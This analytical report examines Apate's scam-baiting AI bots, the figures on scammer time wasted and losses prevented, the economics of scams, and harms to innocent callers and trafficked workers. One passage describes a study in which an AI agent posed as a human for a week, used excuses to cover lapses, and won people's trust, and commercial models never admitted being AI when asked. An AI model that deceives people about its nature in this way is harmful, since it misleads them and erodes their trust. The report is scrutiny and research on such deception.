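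If a bank freezes an account minutes after a scammer gives its number to a bot, the scammer may realize that the victim is not real, hang up, and avoid similar victims in future. The bank could instead leave the account open for a while and quietly stop its own customers from paying into it, which would give the bot time to collect more account numbers. Meanwhile, customers of banks that had not received the alert could still lose money to the scammer.

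## Working out what 17 years of wasted time is worth

Apate has not published a count of the payments its information stopped, so its best-known measure of success is still the time its bots have wasted. Seventeen years is about 149,000 hours, or an average of 3 minutes 35 seconds for each of 2.5 million conversations.

This assumes that Apate's years are made up of 24-hour days. If Apate meant working years of 2,000 hours, the total would be 34,000 hours and the average conversation would last 49 seconds. Figures from the TPG pilot suggest 24-hour days. Reverseau reports that scammers spent 155,000 minutes with TPG's bots, which is 108 days at 24 hours a day, and GSMA gives the same pilot's total as more than 100 days.

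| Figures | Hours | Conversations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPG pilot, 100 days (GSMA) | 2,400 | 280,000 | 31 seconds |
| TPG pilot, 155,000 minutes (Reverseau) | 2,583 | 280,000 | 33 seconds |
| TPG to December 2025, seven months (Niesche) | About 5,110 | 435,000 | 42 seconds |
| All of Apate's bots to October 2026 | 149,000 | 2.5 million | 3 minutes 35 seconds |

TPG's calls seem to have got longer. Subtracting the pilot's figures from the December total in Niesche's article leaves about 2,500 hours for the later calls, or roughly a minute each. The bots may have improved, or TPG may have started diverting calls more likely to have a person on the line.

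Even if the nearly 590,000 calls that TPG had diverted by October 2026 lasted a minute each, they would add up to less than 10,000 hours, about 7% of Apate's total. The other 1.9 million conversations would then have to average more than four minutes to make up the rest.

Most of the 17 years must also be recent. In June 2025 Kaafar told the Australian Department of Education that the bots were wasting a total of 600 hours of scammers' time a month. At that rate, 17 years of wasted time would take more than 20 years to build up. To reach the total by October 2026, the bots must have averaged about 9,000 hours a month after that interview, fifteen times as much. Apate may have grown that fast or changed what it counts.

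### The average call and the longest call

GSMA says the longest call in the TPG pilot lasted 54 minutes, about 100 times the average, but Reverseau gives 31 minutes. Kaafar told Marketplace in 2025 that the bots could keep scammers on the phone for up to 50 minutes, and in some cases hours.

Reverseau also gives 2.6 minutes as the average length of an "interaction", which seems to contradict the half-minute average. Both could be right if an interaction means a call where both sides talked. At 2.6 minutes each, 155,000 minutes is about 60,000 interactions, so nearly four in five of the diverted calls would have ended before any conversation began.

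The invented distribution below, for 1,000 calls, fits both averages.

| What happens | Calls | Length of each | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller hangs up at once | 790 | 1 second | 2% |
| A short exchange | 150 | 30 seconds | 13% |
| The scammer gets some way into the script | 50 | 4 minutes | 36% |
| A long call | 10 | 27 minutes | 48% |

The average call here lasts 33 seconds, but the typical call lasts one second, and the 60 longest calls account for 84% of the total time. Some of the shortest calls probably waste nobody's time, because automatic diallers drop calls when no scammer is free to talk. The length of the longest call is an even worse guide to a typical call than the average is, because it tends to rise with the number of calls, even if the bots get no better.

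### How many scammers the bots kept busy

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works 2,000 hours, so 149,000 hours is about 75 years of full-time work. If the bots used up this time over two years, they occupied the equivalent of 37 full-time scammers, or about 20 if the scammers work twelve hours a day, six days a week.

*CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers* (2026), another unsigned post on the Reverseau site, cites a United States Institute of Peace estimate that 500,000 people work as scammers worldwide. Thirty-seven people are about one in 13,000 of them. If all 500,000 had shared the 17 years equally, each would have lost 18 minutes.

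A worldwide comparison is unfair to a company that works mainly in Australia. If only 2% of the scammers, or 10,000 people, targeted Australians, the bots would have occupied about 0.4% of those scammers.

During the TPG pilot, scammers spent a total of 108 days talking to bots over about four months, so on average fewer than one scammer was on the line at any moment. Creating ten times as many personas would not have wasted more of the scammers' time unless TPG had also sent Apate more calls.

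### How to count time in text chats

Text chats are harder to measure, because scammers and bots can both run many at once and leave each one for hours. In *How CBA is using AI bots to trap and disrupt global scammers*, Eyers (2026) describes visiting Commonwealth Bank's Pollen Team in April 2026 and finding six workers managing thousands of simultaneous conversations. The Reverseau post gives the number as 2,249 on one Thursday afternoon.

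If that many chats were always open, and Apate counted every hour a chat stayed open as an hour of a scammer's time, the bank's bots alone would reach 17 years in less than three days. Apate must therefore count text chats some other way or leave them out, but it has not published its method.

In one of the bank's chats, a scammer posing as Elon Musk tried to sell Tesla shares. The chat ran to 258 messages over 48 hours. If the scammer wrote half of them, the time lost could be any of the following.

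| Method | Time counted |
|---|---|
| From the first message to the last | 48 hours |
| The same, divided among 20 chats that the scammer runs at once | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 30 seconds for each of the scammer's messages | 65 minutes |
| 10 seconds for each, because the scammer mostly pastes prepared text | 22 minutes |

The first method gives more than 130 times as much as the last. The bot can't measure how long the scammer spent reading and typing, which is the time that matters, but it can record when each message arrived. If the scammer answers 20 seconds after the bot writes, the answer took at most 20 seconds. Apate could add up these gaps, counting any gap longer than, say, a minute as one minute. For this chat, that would give at most 2 hours 9 minutes.

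The chat was useful to the bank, however long it took, because the bot got an Australian account number. The scammer had first asked for bitcoin, but the bot persisted.

### Why people who never pay hurt a scammer

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the economics of these scams in 2012 in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* Sending an email costs almost nothing, but following up a reply takes work. An implausible story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer spends less time on them, and the few who still answer are the most likely to pay.

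Let *d* be the share of *N* possible targets who would pay if the scammer pursued them. The scammer pursues a share *t* of these people and a share *f* of everyone else. Each success brings in *G*, and each failure costs *C*, mostly in time. The scammer's profit is

*N*(*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*)

Because *d* is small, *f* applies to nearly everyone. A telecom firm's filter has the same problem with innocent calls.

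Suppose 1,000 people answer a scam and the scammer pursues them all. Twenty pay $1,000 each, and each of the other 980 costs the scammer $10 in time. The scammer makes $20,000 − $9,800 = $10,200. If 1,000 bots also answer and each also costs $10 in time, the profit falls to $200, although the scammer has still robbed 20 people. The bots protect future victims if the scammer then gives up.

A bot can do more damage to a scammer than an ordinary doubter can, because an implausible story doesn't put it off and it can pose as the sort of trusting person the story is meant to find. The scammer can respond by pursuing fewer people, but this also means giving up on some real victims who look like bots. Those victims would be safer even though no bot was talking to the scammer at the time.

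However, the $10 cost is too high for most of Apate's conversations, because three minutes with a bot costs a scammer much less than half an hour with a person who then refuses to pay.

### What the bots could do to a scammer's income

How much the bots reduce a scammer's income depends on what share of the respondents are bots and how long each one keeps the scammer occupied.

Suppose a scammer spends an average of one hour on each real respondent, including those who never pay. If half of all respondents are bots and each bot keeps the scammer busy for 3.6 minutes, the scammer needs 63.6 minutes to get through one real respondent and one bot. Income per hour falls by 3.6/63.6, or about 6%. If each bot lasts 44 minutes, as in Kaafar's picnic call, income per hour falls by 44/104, or about 42%.

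More generally, let *b* be the share of respondents who are bots, *m* the minutes a bot lasts and *r* the minutes a real respondent takes. Income per hour falls by

*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*r*)

The table keeps *r* at 60 minutes.

| Share of respondents who are bots | Bot lasts 30 seconds | Bot lasts 3.6 minutes | Bot lasts 44 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 8% |
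| 50% | 0.8% | 6% | 42% |

Nobody has published what share of those who respond to scammers are bots, but half would be extraordinarily high. If 10% were bots, a scammer would hardly notice them if their conversations lasted as long as Apate's average.

The results also depend on the assumption that a real respondent takes one hour. If a real respondent takes only 17 minutes, the average for technical support scams, the falls in the bottom row become 3%, 17% and 72%. Bots therefore do more harm to a scammer who relies on short calls than to one who spends weeks on each victim.

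A scammer can make up for lost time by working longer. In the bottom row, reaching the same number of real people would take 6% more hours with 3.6-minute bots and 73% more with 44-minute bots. The loss is smaller if the scammer would otherwise have been waiting for a call, and almost nothing if software does the scammer's talking.

### Where the savings figures come from

Kaafar said in 2025 that the TPG deployment had helped prevent more than $7.6 million in potential losses, according to Startup Daily. GSMA repeats the figure and attributes it to a methodology from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, but does not describe the methodology. Neither source names the currency, which is presumably Australian dollars. That is A$27 per diverted call, or about A$2,900 per hour of scammers' time.

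Another estimate by Kaafar suggests how the company arrived at this. In June 2025, Kaafar combined the 600 hours a month with an average scam loss of A$2,365, from the government's Scamwatch service, and concluded that the bots were preventing more than A$1.7 million in losses a month. Dividing A$1.7 million by A$2,365 gives 719 prevented losses, or one for every 50 minutes of scammers' time. The same division for the TPG pilot gives 3,214, or one for every 48 minutes.

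The two rates are so close that both savings figures probably come from multiplying the scammers' time by a fixed value. If so, the A$7.6 million isn't separate evidence that the bots reduce losses, because it was calculated by assuming that wasting scammers' time reduces losses.

A success every 50 minutes also seems far too frequent. It would bring in about A$2,800 an hour. At that rate, 385 people working 2,000 hours a year could have taken the entire A$2.18 billion that Australians reported losing to scams in 2025. In Apate's favour, a scammer also spends time dialling and waiting, so an hour of conversation is worth more than an average hour at work. But most of the diverted calls lasted only seconds, and few of those scammers can have been close to a payment.

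National losses provide another check. Reverseau puts Australians' reported losses to phone and text scams at A$121 million for 2024, or about A$40 million for every four months. TPG's four-month pilot would have had to prevent losses equal to 19% of that A$40 million while occupying, on average, fewer than one scammer at a time. Many victims never report their losses, so the true percentage would be lower. But TPG would have blocked many of the pilot's calls anyway, so the saving can't include what those callers would have stolen from the customers they dialled.

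Apate's estimate also depends on the average loss it uses. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, a page from Australia's Economic Accelerator, the government programme that funded some of Apate's development, gives A$2.03 billion in losses and 494,732 reports for 2024. That is about A$4,100 a report, which would raise Apate's estimate by 73%. Neither this average nor the one Apate used is specific to phone scams.

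Another way to value an hour of a scammer's time is to divide what scammers steal by the hours they work. If 500,000 scammers each work 2,000 hours a year, they work a billion hours in total. The Federal Trade Commission estimates that Americans lost close to US$200 billion in 2024, including unreported losses, which would be close to US$200 an hour. Americans' reported losses for 2025 were US$15.9 billion, or about US$16 an hour.

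| Basis | Value of an hour | Value of 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kaafar's estimate of June 2025 | A$2,833 | A$422 million |
| TPG pilot | A$2,942 | A$438 million |
| Estimated US losses in 2024 | US$200 | US$30 million |
| Reported US losses in 2025 | US$16 | US$2.4 million |

The US figures understate the worldwide averages because they leave out victims in other countries, and the size of the workforce is very uncertain. Still, after conversion, Kaafar's rate is about nine times the higher US figure. An hour with a bot could be worth that much only if it replaced an unusually profitable hour.

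### The 76% fall in Commonwealth Bank customers' losses

Some reports connect Apate with a much larger result. 杨 writes that Commonwealth Bank used Apate's information to cut reported scam losses by 76%. That figure comes from the bank, but its announcement, CommBank (2025), does not mention Apate. The figure compares losses in January to June 2025 with those in July to December 2022, when they peaked.

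Most of the fall came before the bots could have had much effect.

| Period | Change in customers' losses | Bots at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 | Scam losses half those of the previous year | Pilot not yet announced |
| July to December 2024 | Fraud and scam losses down more than 70% over two years | Pilot announced in August |
| January to June 2025 | Scam losses 76% below the peak | Larger fleet announced in June |
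| July to December 2025 | Fraud losses down more than 20% on a year earlier | Pollen Team's bots running from August |

The first figure comes from CommBank's *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) and the second from the bank's half-year results. The categories differ slightly, since the second figure includes fraud as well as scams. But if scam losses followed roughly the same path, at most six of the 76 percentage points came after December 2024.

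The bank was also adding other protections during this period. NameCheck, which compares the name and account number a customer enters with other data, stopped an estimated A$40 million in scam payments in the year to June 2024. Customers used CallerCheck, which confirms that a caller is from the bank, 3.8 million times that year. At its August 2025 results briefing, the bank credited the 76% fall to its whole programme against fraud, scams and other financial crime, according to CommBank's *2025 full year results webcast transcript* (2025). 张 also notes that the fall can't be attributed to Apate alone.

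Starting from the peak makes any later fall look larger. Reported losses across Australia also fell, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.18 billion in 2025, or by about 30%. Losses among Commonwealth Bank's customers fell by much more, so something the bank did probably helped. NameCheck and the bank's other controls are more likely explanations than a pilot that began after losses had halved.

The 20% fall in the second half of 2025 fits the bots' timing better, but it has the same problem. CommBank credits the fall to the AI methods behind its alerts to customers about suspicious activity, which rose from 18,000 a day in late 2024 to more than 40,000 a day a year later. ANZ, another large Australian bank, reports that its customers' scam losses fell by about 24% between October 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that losses were falling at other banks too, but ANZ's figures can't show what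 would have happened without the bots, because information from Apate's conversations may reach other banks.

### A trial that would isolate the effect

TPG could measure the effect of its bots by introducing them gradually. It would divide its phone number ranges into ten groups and randomly choose the order in which the groups get bots. At first, it would block suspicious calls to every group. Each month, it would start diverting one more group's suspicious calls to bots instead. New bank controls and changes in the scams would affect all the groups, but in most months only some would have bots, so TPG could compare those with the rest.

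Suppose scam calls fall from 100 to 70 per 1,000 numbers in the groups with bots, and from 100 to 80 in the other groups over the same months. The bots' effect is then a reduction of 10 calls per 1,000 numbers, while a simple before-and-after comparison would give 30.

This design would show whether scammers learn to avoid numbers where bots answer. It would miss most of the benefit of wasted time, because a scammer kept busy by a bot in one group makes fewer calls to every group. TPG could instead turn diversion on and off across its whole network in randomly chosen weeks, but bots that occupy about one scammer at a time would hardly change the total number of scam calls.

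A better test of wasted time would concentrate the bots on a few scam operations. Apate could identify, say, 40 operations by their websites and callback numbers, choose 20 at random and send them as many bots as it could. This might bring the share of bots among an operation's respondents close to the 50% in the income example. Researchers would then compare how many new victims each group contacted and how many operations in each group closed. Apate would have to keep passing on information about all 40, so that the two groups differed only in wasted time.

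Researchers would also have to choose an outcome common enough to measure. Suppose TPG had five million numbers, half of them with bots, and one customer in 2,000 lost money to a phone scam each year. Each half would have about 1,250 victims a year, and chance alone could produce a difference of 100 between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% reduction, the trial would have to run for about three and a half years. Money lost would be even harder to use, because a few large losses could determine the result. Scam calls are far more frequent, so a trial that counted them would take less time, but fewer calls might not mean fewer victims.

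TPG could cheaply test whether it needs a language model by sending a random third of the diverted calls to fixed recordings like Lenny's, another third to Apate's bots and the rest to the usual blocking message. If Apate's bots held scammers only slightly longer than the recordings did, their extra value would have to come from the information they collect.

The value of that information needs a separate test. A bank could record when a bot first reported each mule account and when the same account first came up in some other way, such as a victim's complaint. Without the bot, the bank would probably have let through the scam payments it stopped between those two dates. This test doesn't require withholding warnings about mule accounts from some customers to see who loses money, which a bank can't reasonably do.

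## What happens when the scammers use AI too

A bot that keeps a worker in a scam call centre busy for an hour stops that worker from talking to a victim. But if an AI program does the scammer's talking, the operator can start another copy for the next victim and pay only for the extra computing and phone time. One of the baiters Alsyefi and colleagues interviewed dreamed of having 30 bots talking to scammers at all times. That many bots could tie up a call centre with 30 workers, but they would only add to the running costs of an automated one.

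### Drafting messages or running the conversation

Scammers can have AI draft messages for a worker to check and send, or have it run the whole conversation. If AI only drafts the messages, a time-wasting bot still takes up the worker's time, but less of it per message.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how scammers use AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, are made to run scams. These insiders ran romance scams that led to fake investments. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in a rough draft or the victim's latest messages, asked for a reply, a translation or a warmer tone, and copied the result back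 into the chat.

Fewer than 35% of the 34 described more advanced uses, such as generating varied opening messages or letting one worker answer several victims at once. Software was beginning to take over first contact and early chats, but the researchers heard of no operation where it did all the trust-building or ran a whole scam.

Much of the remaining work would be easy to automate. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, mostly by following written playbooks. Senior staff took over when a victim was ready to invest, and insiders considered this stage too important to leave to software. If scam operations automate this way, a time-wasting bot will use up valuable time only once it reaches a senior scammer. It first has to pass the early screening, in which workers ask about age, job, family and investment experience and drop people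 who seem poor, doubtful or slow to reply.

The evidence from 2026 is less detailed. In KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's examples of AI use include fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos. A scammer could use any of these and still talk to the victim personally. According to Сизов, the FBI also says investment scammers use AI to hold conversations, but the article doesn't report how often this happens without a person involved.

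It can be hard to tell from outside whether a person or an AI is replying. Yao and colleagues contacted one seller on Telegram, and an account labelled as a bot explained how to order. The conversation then changed in a way that suggested a person had taken over, but the researchers couldn't rule out a language model.

### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI published separate figures for AI for the first time in April 2026. It received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. PPC Land gives the totals for all internet crime as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion, so the complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the losses.

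In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the label "AI Related" can apply to a complaint about any type of crime. It doesn't mean that the victim talked to software, since a faked photograph or video could also lead someone to mention AI. Victims may also suspect AI where there was none, or fail to notice it, as they probably would if a scammer had used ChatGPT to polish messages. The FBI acknowledges that the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

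The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to involve large sums anyway, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative. Even among investment scams, AI-related complaints account for only 7% of the losses. If the compound workers' use of ChatGPT is typical, AI played some part in a much larger share.

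The Consumer Federation of America gives a higher estimate of $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation estimates that losses to all online crime were about 7.1 times what people reported to the FBI, and $893 million multiplied by 7.1 is $6.3 billion. The higher estimate therefore seems to adjust for unreported losses without adding new evidence about AI.

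### A week of texting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could build trust without a person's help. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent.

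The human partners and the AI agent both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and kept the conversation platonic. The human partners were recruited from the university and had six hours of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarized each day's chat so that the agent could refer back to it. Other software split long messages, added small typos, delayed replies and took the agent offline at night. When the agent forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and such excuses usually worked.

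At the end of the week, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. The AI scored higher on the average of all the scales (*p* = 0.007), which means a difference this large would be unlikely if people trusted both partners equally. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (*p* = 0.004). For reliability (*p* = 0.076) and trust in an online setting (*p* = 0.085), the AI's lead could more easily be due to chance.

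On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% agreed, compared with 18% when the human asked. Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. With so few people, a standard test for paired results would find the difference significant at the 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle app from the human and a productivity app from the AI.

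The study has other limits. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and most participants came from a university community. The researchers required participants to keep chatting, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. The human partners weren't experienced scammers, so the result doesn't show that AI outperforms real scammers. But the models were old by late 2026, and current ones may do better.

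Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. This may be partly hindsight, but it suggests that the messages contained clues. Asking directly would not have helped. The researchers put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three commercial models playing the same role. They asked each model each question 20 times, and none admitted to being an AI. Direct questions therefore can't expose either an automated scammer or a scambaiting bot.

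### What an hour costs each side

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than an AI model. This is plausible, but the difference may be small. In *Game of Phones*, Basta and colleagues estimate that the language model behind a baiting bot costs $0.10 to $0.30 per conversation at DeepSeek's prices. If that estimate is for a conversation of average length, which is 42 turns, each reply costs 0.24 to 0.71 cents. Suppose a compound worker sends 1,200 messages in a twelve-hour day. The model could write the same number for about $2.90 to $8.60. A compound might be able to house and feed an unpaid worker for that amount. A simpler scam program that made one model request per reply, instead of the baiting bot's three, would cost about a third as much.

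Phone conversations also need speech recognition, speech synthesis and a phone line. The table assumes that these cost each side's bot 5 cents a minute and that a human caller costs $5 an hour in wages and overheads. It converts turns to minutes at the pace of human baiting calls.

| Conversation | Scammer's cost per hour | Baiter's cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human scammer and bot, by phone | $5.00 | $3.41 to $4.22 |
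| Two bots, by phone | $3.14 to $3.41 | $3.41 to $4.22 |
| Two bots, in writing at the same pace | $0.14 to $0.41 | $0.41 to $1.22 |

When two bots talk, the baiter pays slightly more than the scammer by phone and three times as much in writing, because the baiter's bot makes more model requests. The baiter could reverse this by using recordings like Lenny's, which need no language model. However, an automated scammer might soon learn to recognize them.

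A human scammer's hour costs the operation more than the $5, because the worker could have spent it on a real victim. Even the estimate based only on reported US losses valued that hour at about US$16. If software does the work instead, the operation loses little more than $3 an hour. If Apate's bots had spent all 149,000 hours talking to software, scammers would have lost about half a million dollars, and running the bots would have cost at least as much.

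### Tests of bots against bots

Researchers have set scam bots against baiting bots only in simulations. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Basta and colleagues found that the scam bots were less convincing than the bots playing victims. GPT-4 rated how natural the scam bots sounded between 1.23 and 2.29 out of 3, well below the victims' scores. The scam bots gave contrived reasons for requesting personal details and repeated themselves, which the researchers attribute to the models' ethical training. Criminals might avoid that problem by using models without such limits.

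*Game of Phones* produced more even contests. The scammer won 41% of the games when DeepSeek played both sides, 49% with GPT-4 and 88% with Mixtral. Because the same model always played both sides, we can't tell from these results what happens when one side has a better model. The scammer could win without the full card details, which it got in only 11% to 24% of the games. Reassurance was its most common tactic in the games it won. When the scammer used it, the bots tended to hand over their invented details too easily, which shortened the conversation.

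A short conversation may be an advantage if the scammer's time is worth little. In a sample dialogue in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), Grok 4 plays an investment adviser and Llama 3.1 plays the victim, who agrees within seven turns to make a test deposit. A baiting bot that agreed as quickly could ask where to send the money and then end the conversation.

### Whether automated scammers still reveal accounts

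Wasting a scammer's time loses its value when the scammer is a bot, but account details remain useful because an automated scam still needs somewhere for victims to send money. But AI may make bank accounts easier to replace if scammers can open them with forged identity documents. Automated scammers may also be better at recognizing bots and leave before revealing anything.

Satyam and colleagues explored this in their mathematical model by varying together the scammer's ability to detect bots and how closely the bot mimics a victim, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

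| Scammer's detection | Bot's mimicry | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36.7% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% |

If only the scammers improve, the bots get almost nothing. Satyam and colleagues also conclude that the bots come out ahead when both sides improve at the same pace, but their figures don't quite test this. In their "equal pace" series, the bots' mimicry is always ahead of the scammers' detection, at 0.25 against 0.10, then 0.50 against 0.25, then 0.75 against 0.50. The series therefore shows only that bots do well if they stay ahead.

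The researchers also modeled what might happen if AI made scams cheaper to run. When they cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, conversations grew from 9.9 turns to 13.4 because scammers stopped giving up. The disclosure rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the scammer's average payoff per conversation also rose by more than a third. An operator of baiting bots would therefore have seen more wasted time and more disclosed accounts even though scammers were doing better.

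AI could also help scammers contact more people. If a scammer makes eight times as many contacts and the number of bots stays the same, the bots' share of contacts in the model falls from 30% to about 4%. The scammer then has less reason to be suspicious, and the disclosure rate rises from 16.4% to 39.4%. But the scammer talks to about 3,800 real people, instead of 750, before the bots have exposed all 50 of the scammer's mule accounts. To keep the bots' share at 30%, the baiters would need eight times as many bots. In the model's standard setting, scamming becomes unprofitable only once the bots' share reaches somewhere between 55% and 60%.

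These figures are rough. The tests of cost and of contacts start from the same settings, so the gap between their initial disclosure rates, 21.8% and 16.4%, shows roughly how much chance affects the results. The model also assumes that scammers never replace a lost account and never share what they learn. A real operation that ran all its conversations through one program could easily search them for reused phrases. It could also ask each new contact for a small card payment before revealing an account. That would put off some real victims, but it would stop any bot using an invented card.

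## Avoiding harm to innocent callers, account holders and forced workers

A bot that can fool scammers can also fool an innocent person whose call reaches it by mistake. For example, a clinic's call to move an appointment may look suspicious because clinics ring many people a day, or because a scammer has spoofed the clinic's number. If the call is sent to a bot playing an agreeable old man, the bot may accept the new time. The clinic would then record that the patient had agreed, but the patient would never hear about the change. Blocking the call would do less harm, because the clinic would know that it hadn't got through. A debt adviser whose call reached the bot might discuss a client's finances with it.

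### Recognizing and releasing an innocent caller

GSMA does not explain how TPG's "false positive escape" recognizes such calls. A telecom firm could start by checking its own call records. If the customer called the same number the day before, the caller is probably returning that call.

The bot could also test callers by answering with a name that isn't the customer's. A clinic trying to reach the customer will say that it has the wrong number. A scammer dialling at random will probably carry on, though one with stolen customer data might not. A request for a date of birth does little to distinguish them, because clinics ask for it to protect patients' privacy and scammers to steal identities.

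Optus announced a test for callers, planned for July 2025, that doesn't require conversation. According to 1Stream, some callers hear a random three-digit number and have three attempts to enter it before the call ends. This stops simple automatic diallers, but a human scammer can pass it as easily as an innocent caller can.

Any such test will also release some scammers. Suppose 5,600 of the 280,000 calls in TPG's pilot were innocent, which is one possible reading of its 98% accuracy figure. A test that released 95% of the innocent calls and 1% of the scam calls would release 5,320 innocent calls and 2,744 scam calls. About a third of the released calls would then be scams, so it might be safer to send all released calls to voicemail than to the customer.

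Another 280 innocent callers would still be talking to bots. To protect them, the bot could refuse to take messages or confirm appointments. If it remained unsure about a caller, it could play the notice that TPG plays to blocked callers, which tells them to contact their provider and quote a reference number. The firm could also text the customer the number and time of any diverted call that showed no sign of a scam.

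Written conversations leave more time for checks. Chatterbox stops writing if the other person does. Spokoyny and colleagues ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam and removed contact details from their transcripts. One human baiter told Alsyefi and colleagues that their forum removes legitimate numbers from its lists so that members don't bait innocent people. Another checks that a persona's address doesn't belong to a real person.

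### Innocent account holders

If a bank freezes an uninvolved person's account because a scammer gave its details to a bot, the owner may be unable to pay rent. Neither Apate nor its customers appear to have published how often this happens.

The bank could prevent much of this harm by first checking whether money arrives from strangers and leaves within minutes. Suppose bots report 1,000 accounts and 75% of them are mule accounts. Freezing them all would harm 250 innocent people. Now suppose that 90% of the mule accounts but only 2% of the innocent ones show this pattern. If the bank freezes only the accounts that show it, it will freeze 675 mule accounts and five innocent ones. It can put the remaining accounts, including the other 75 mule accounts, on a watch list until it has more evidence.

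Some real mule accounts belong to people held in scam compounds. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 survivors of scam operations in 2025 and reviewed testimony from others for *A Wicked Problem* (2026). Some said the operators had forced them to open bank accounts or hand over the details of existing ones. Experts told the office that such people may permanently lose access to banking. One Thai woman faced criminal charges over her accounts even after her rescue. A bank may have to freeze an account like hers, but it could offer the owner a basic account with limits on incoming payments.

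In Australia, the account holder can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, whose decisions can bind the bank. Complaining may be difficult because anti-money-laundering laws can restrict what a bank tells customers about its suspicions, so the account holder may not know that there is a transcript to dispute.

The Scams Prevention Framework will also encourage banks to act before they are certain of a scam. It protects a firm from civil claims for disrupting a suspected scam for up to 28 days while the firm investigates. The firm must act in good faith and in proportion to the evidence, and must promptly reverse the action if it finds no scam. But a freeze could leave an innocent customer without wages or rent money for those 28 days, so a bank should investigate the most disruptive freezes first.

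### Quotas and punishment in scam compounds

The person a bot keeps talking may be working under threat of violence. OHCHR cites estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations, and says operators deceived most of those in compounds about the work or the conditions. A bot can't identify these workers by how they speak. BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds* (2026) describes Akshit, an educated man with perfect English who had worked in banks and call centres. In 2024 he accepted a job in Cambodia for twice what he earned in India, and ended up in a compound.

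Many operators set monetary targets for their workers. A Thai survivor told OHCHR that the target was $9,500 a day and that workers who missed it were fined, beaten or sold to a harsher compound. A Sri Lankan survivor said that operators held workers in water containers for hours if they missed monthly targets. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2025) described a team of ten that had to bring in at least 20 million pesos a month, roughly US$350,000. When the team failed, its bosses made the workers run laps in the midday sun or squat until they collapsed.

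Others set a deadline for each victim. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took from India to Myanmar, had four days to make each person fall in love. Associated Press' *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) reports that he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors walked around with electric batons. He has photographs of injuries he says he got when his employers beat him for underperforming. A Filipina worker in The Star's *Scam centre survivors tell of beatings, abuse in Myanmar* (2025) also had only days to draw in each target, under threat of beatings or electric shocks.

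These accounts come from people who got out and agreed to talk, so they can't show what share of workers are punished this way. But survivors of different compounds, speaking to different organizations, describe much the same system.

Not everyone the bots talk to works in a compound. The compounds mostly run romance and investment scams in writing, so Commonwealth Bank's chats about investments are more likely to involve compound workers than the phone calls TPG's bots answer. The bank has not published an estimate of how many of these chats do.

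### Could wasted hours lead to punishment?

No published study appears to have measured whether scambaiting causes workers to be punished. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that much of the labour behind these scams is forced, but conclude in their ethics statement that their work should cause scammers no tangible injury because they don't try to identify anyone. They do not discuss what happens to a worker who spends weeks talking to a bot and misses a target.

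An account from XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, comes closest to linking lost time with punishment. Awng, a worker in Myanmar's Wa State, said that anyone who went ten days without success had to do 800 sit-ups and run for an hour.

Suppose a worker under this rule finds an average of three victims every ten days, at random times. The chance of finding none in ten days is e^(−3), or about 5%. If bots take up a share *x* of the worker's time, the chance rises to e^(−3(1−*x*)). The values of *x* in the table come from the earlier estimates of a scammer's lost income, which assume an hour for each real respondent.

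| Bots the worker meets | Time lost | Chance of ten days without success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% |
| 10% of respondents, 3.6 minutes each | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| 50% of respondents, 3.6 minutes each | 6% | 5.9% |
| 50% of respondents, 44 minutes each | 42% | 18% |

Scammers' conversations with bots are probably too rare and brief now to add much to one worker's risk, but a campaign large enough to ruin a scam operation could more than triple that risk.

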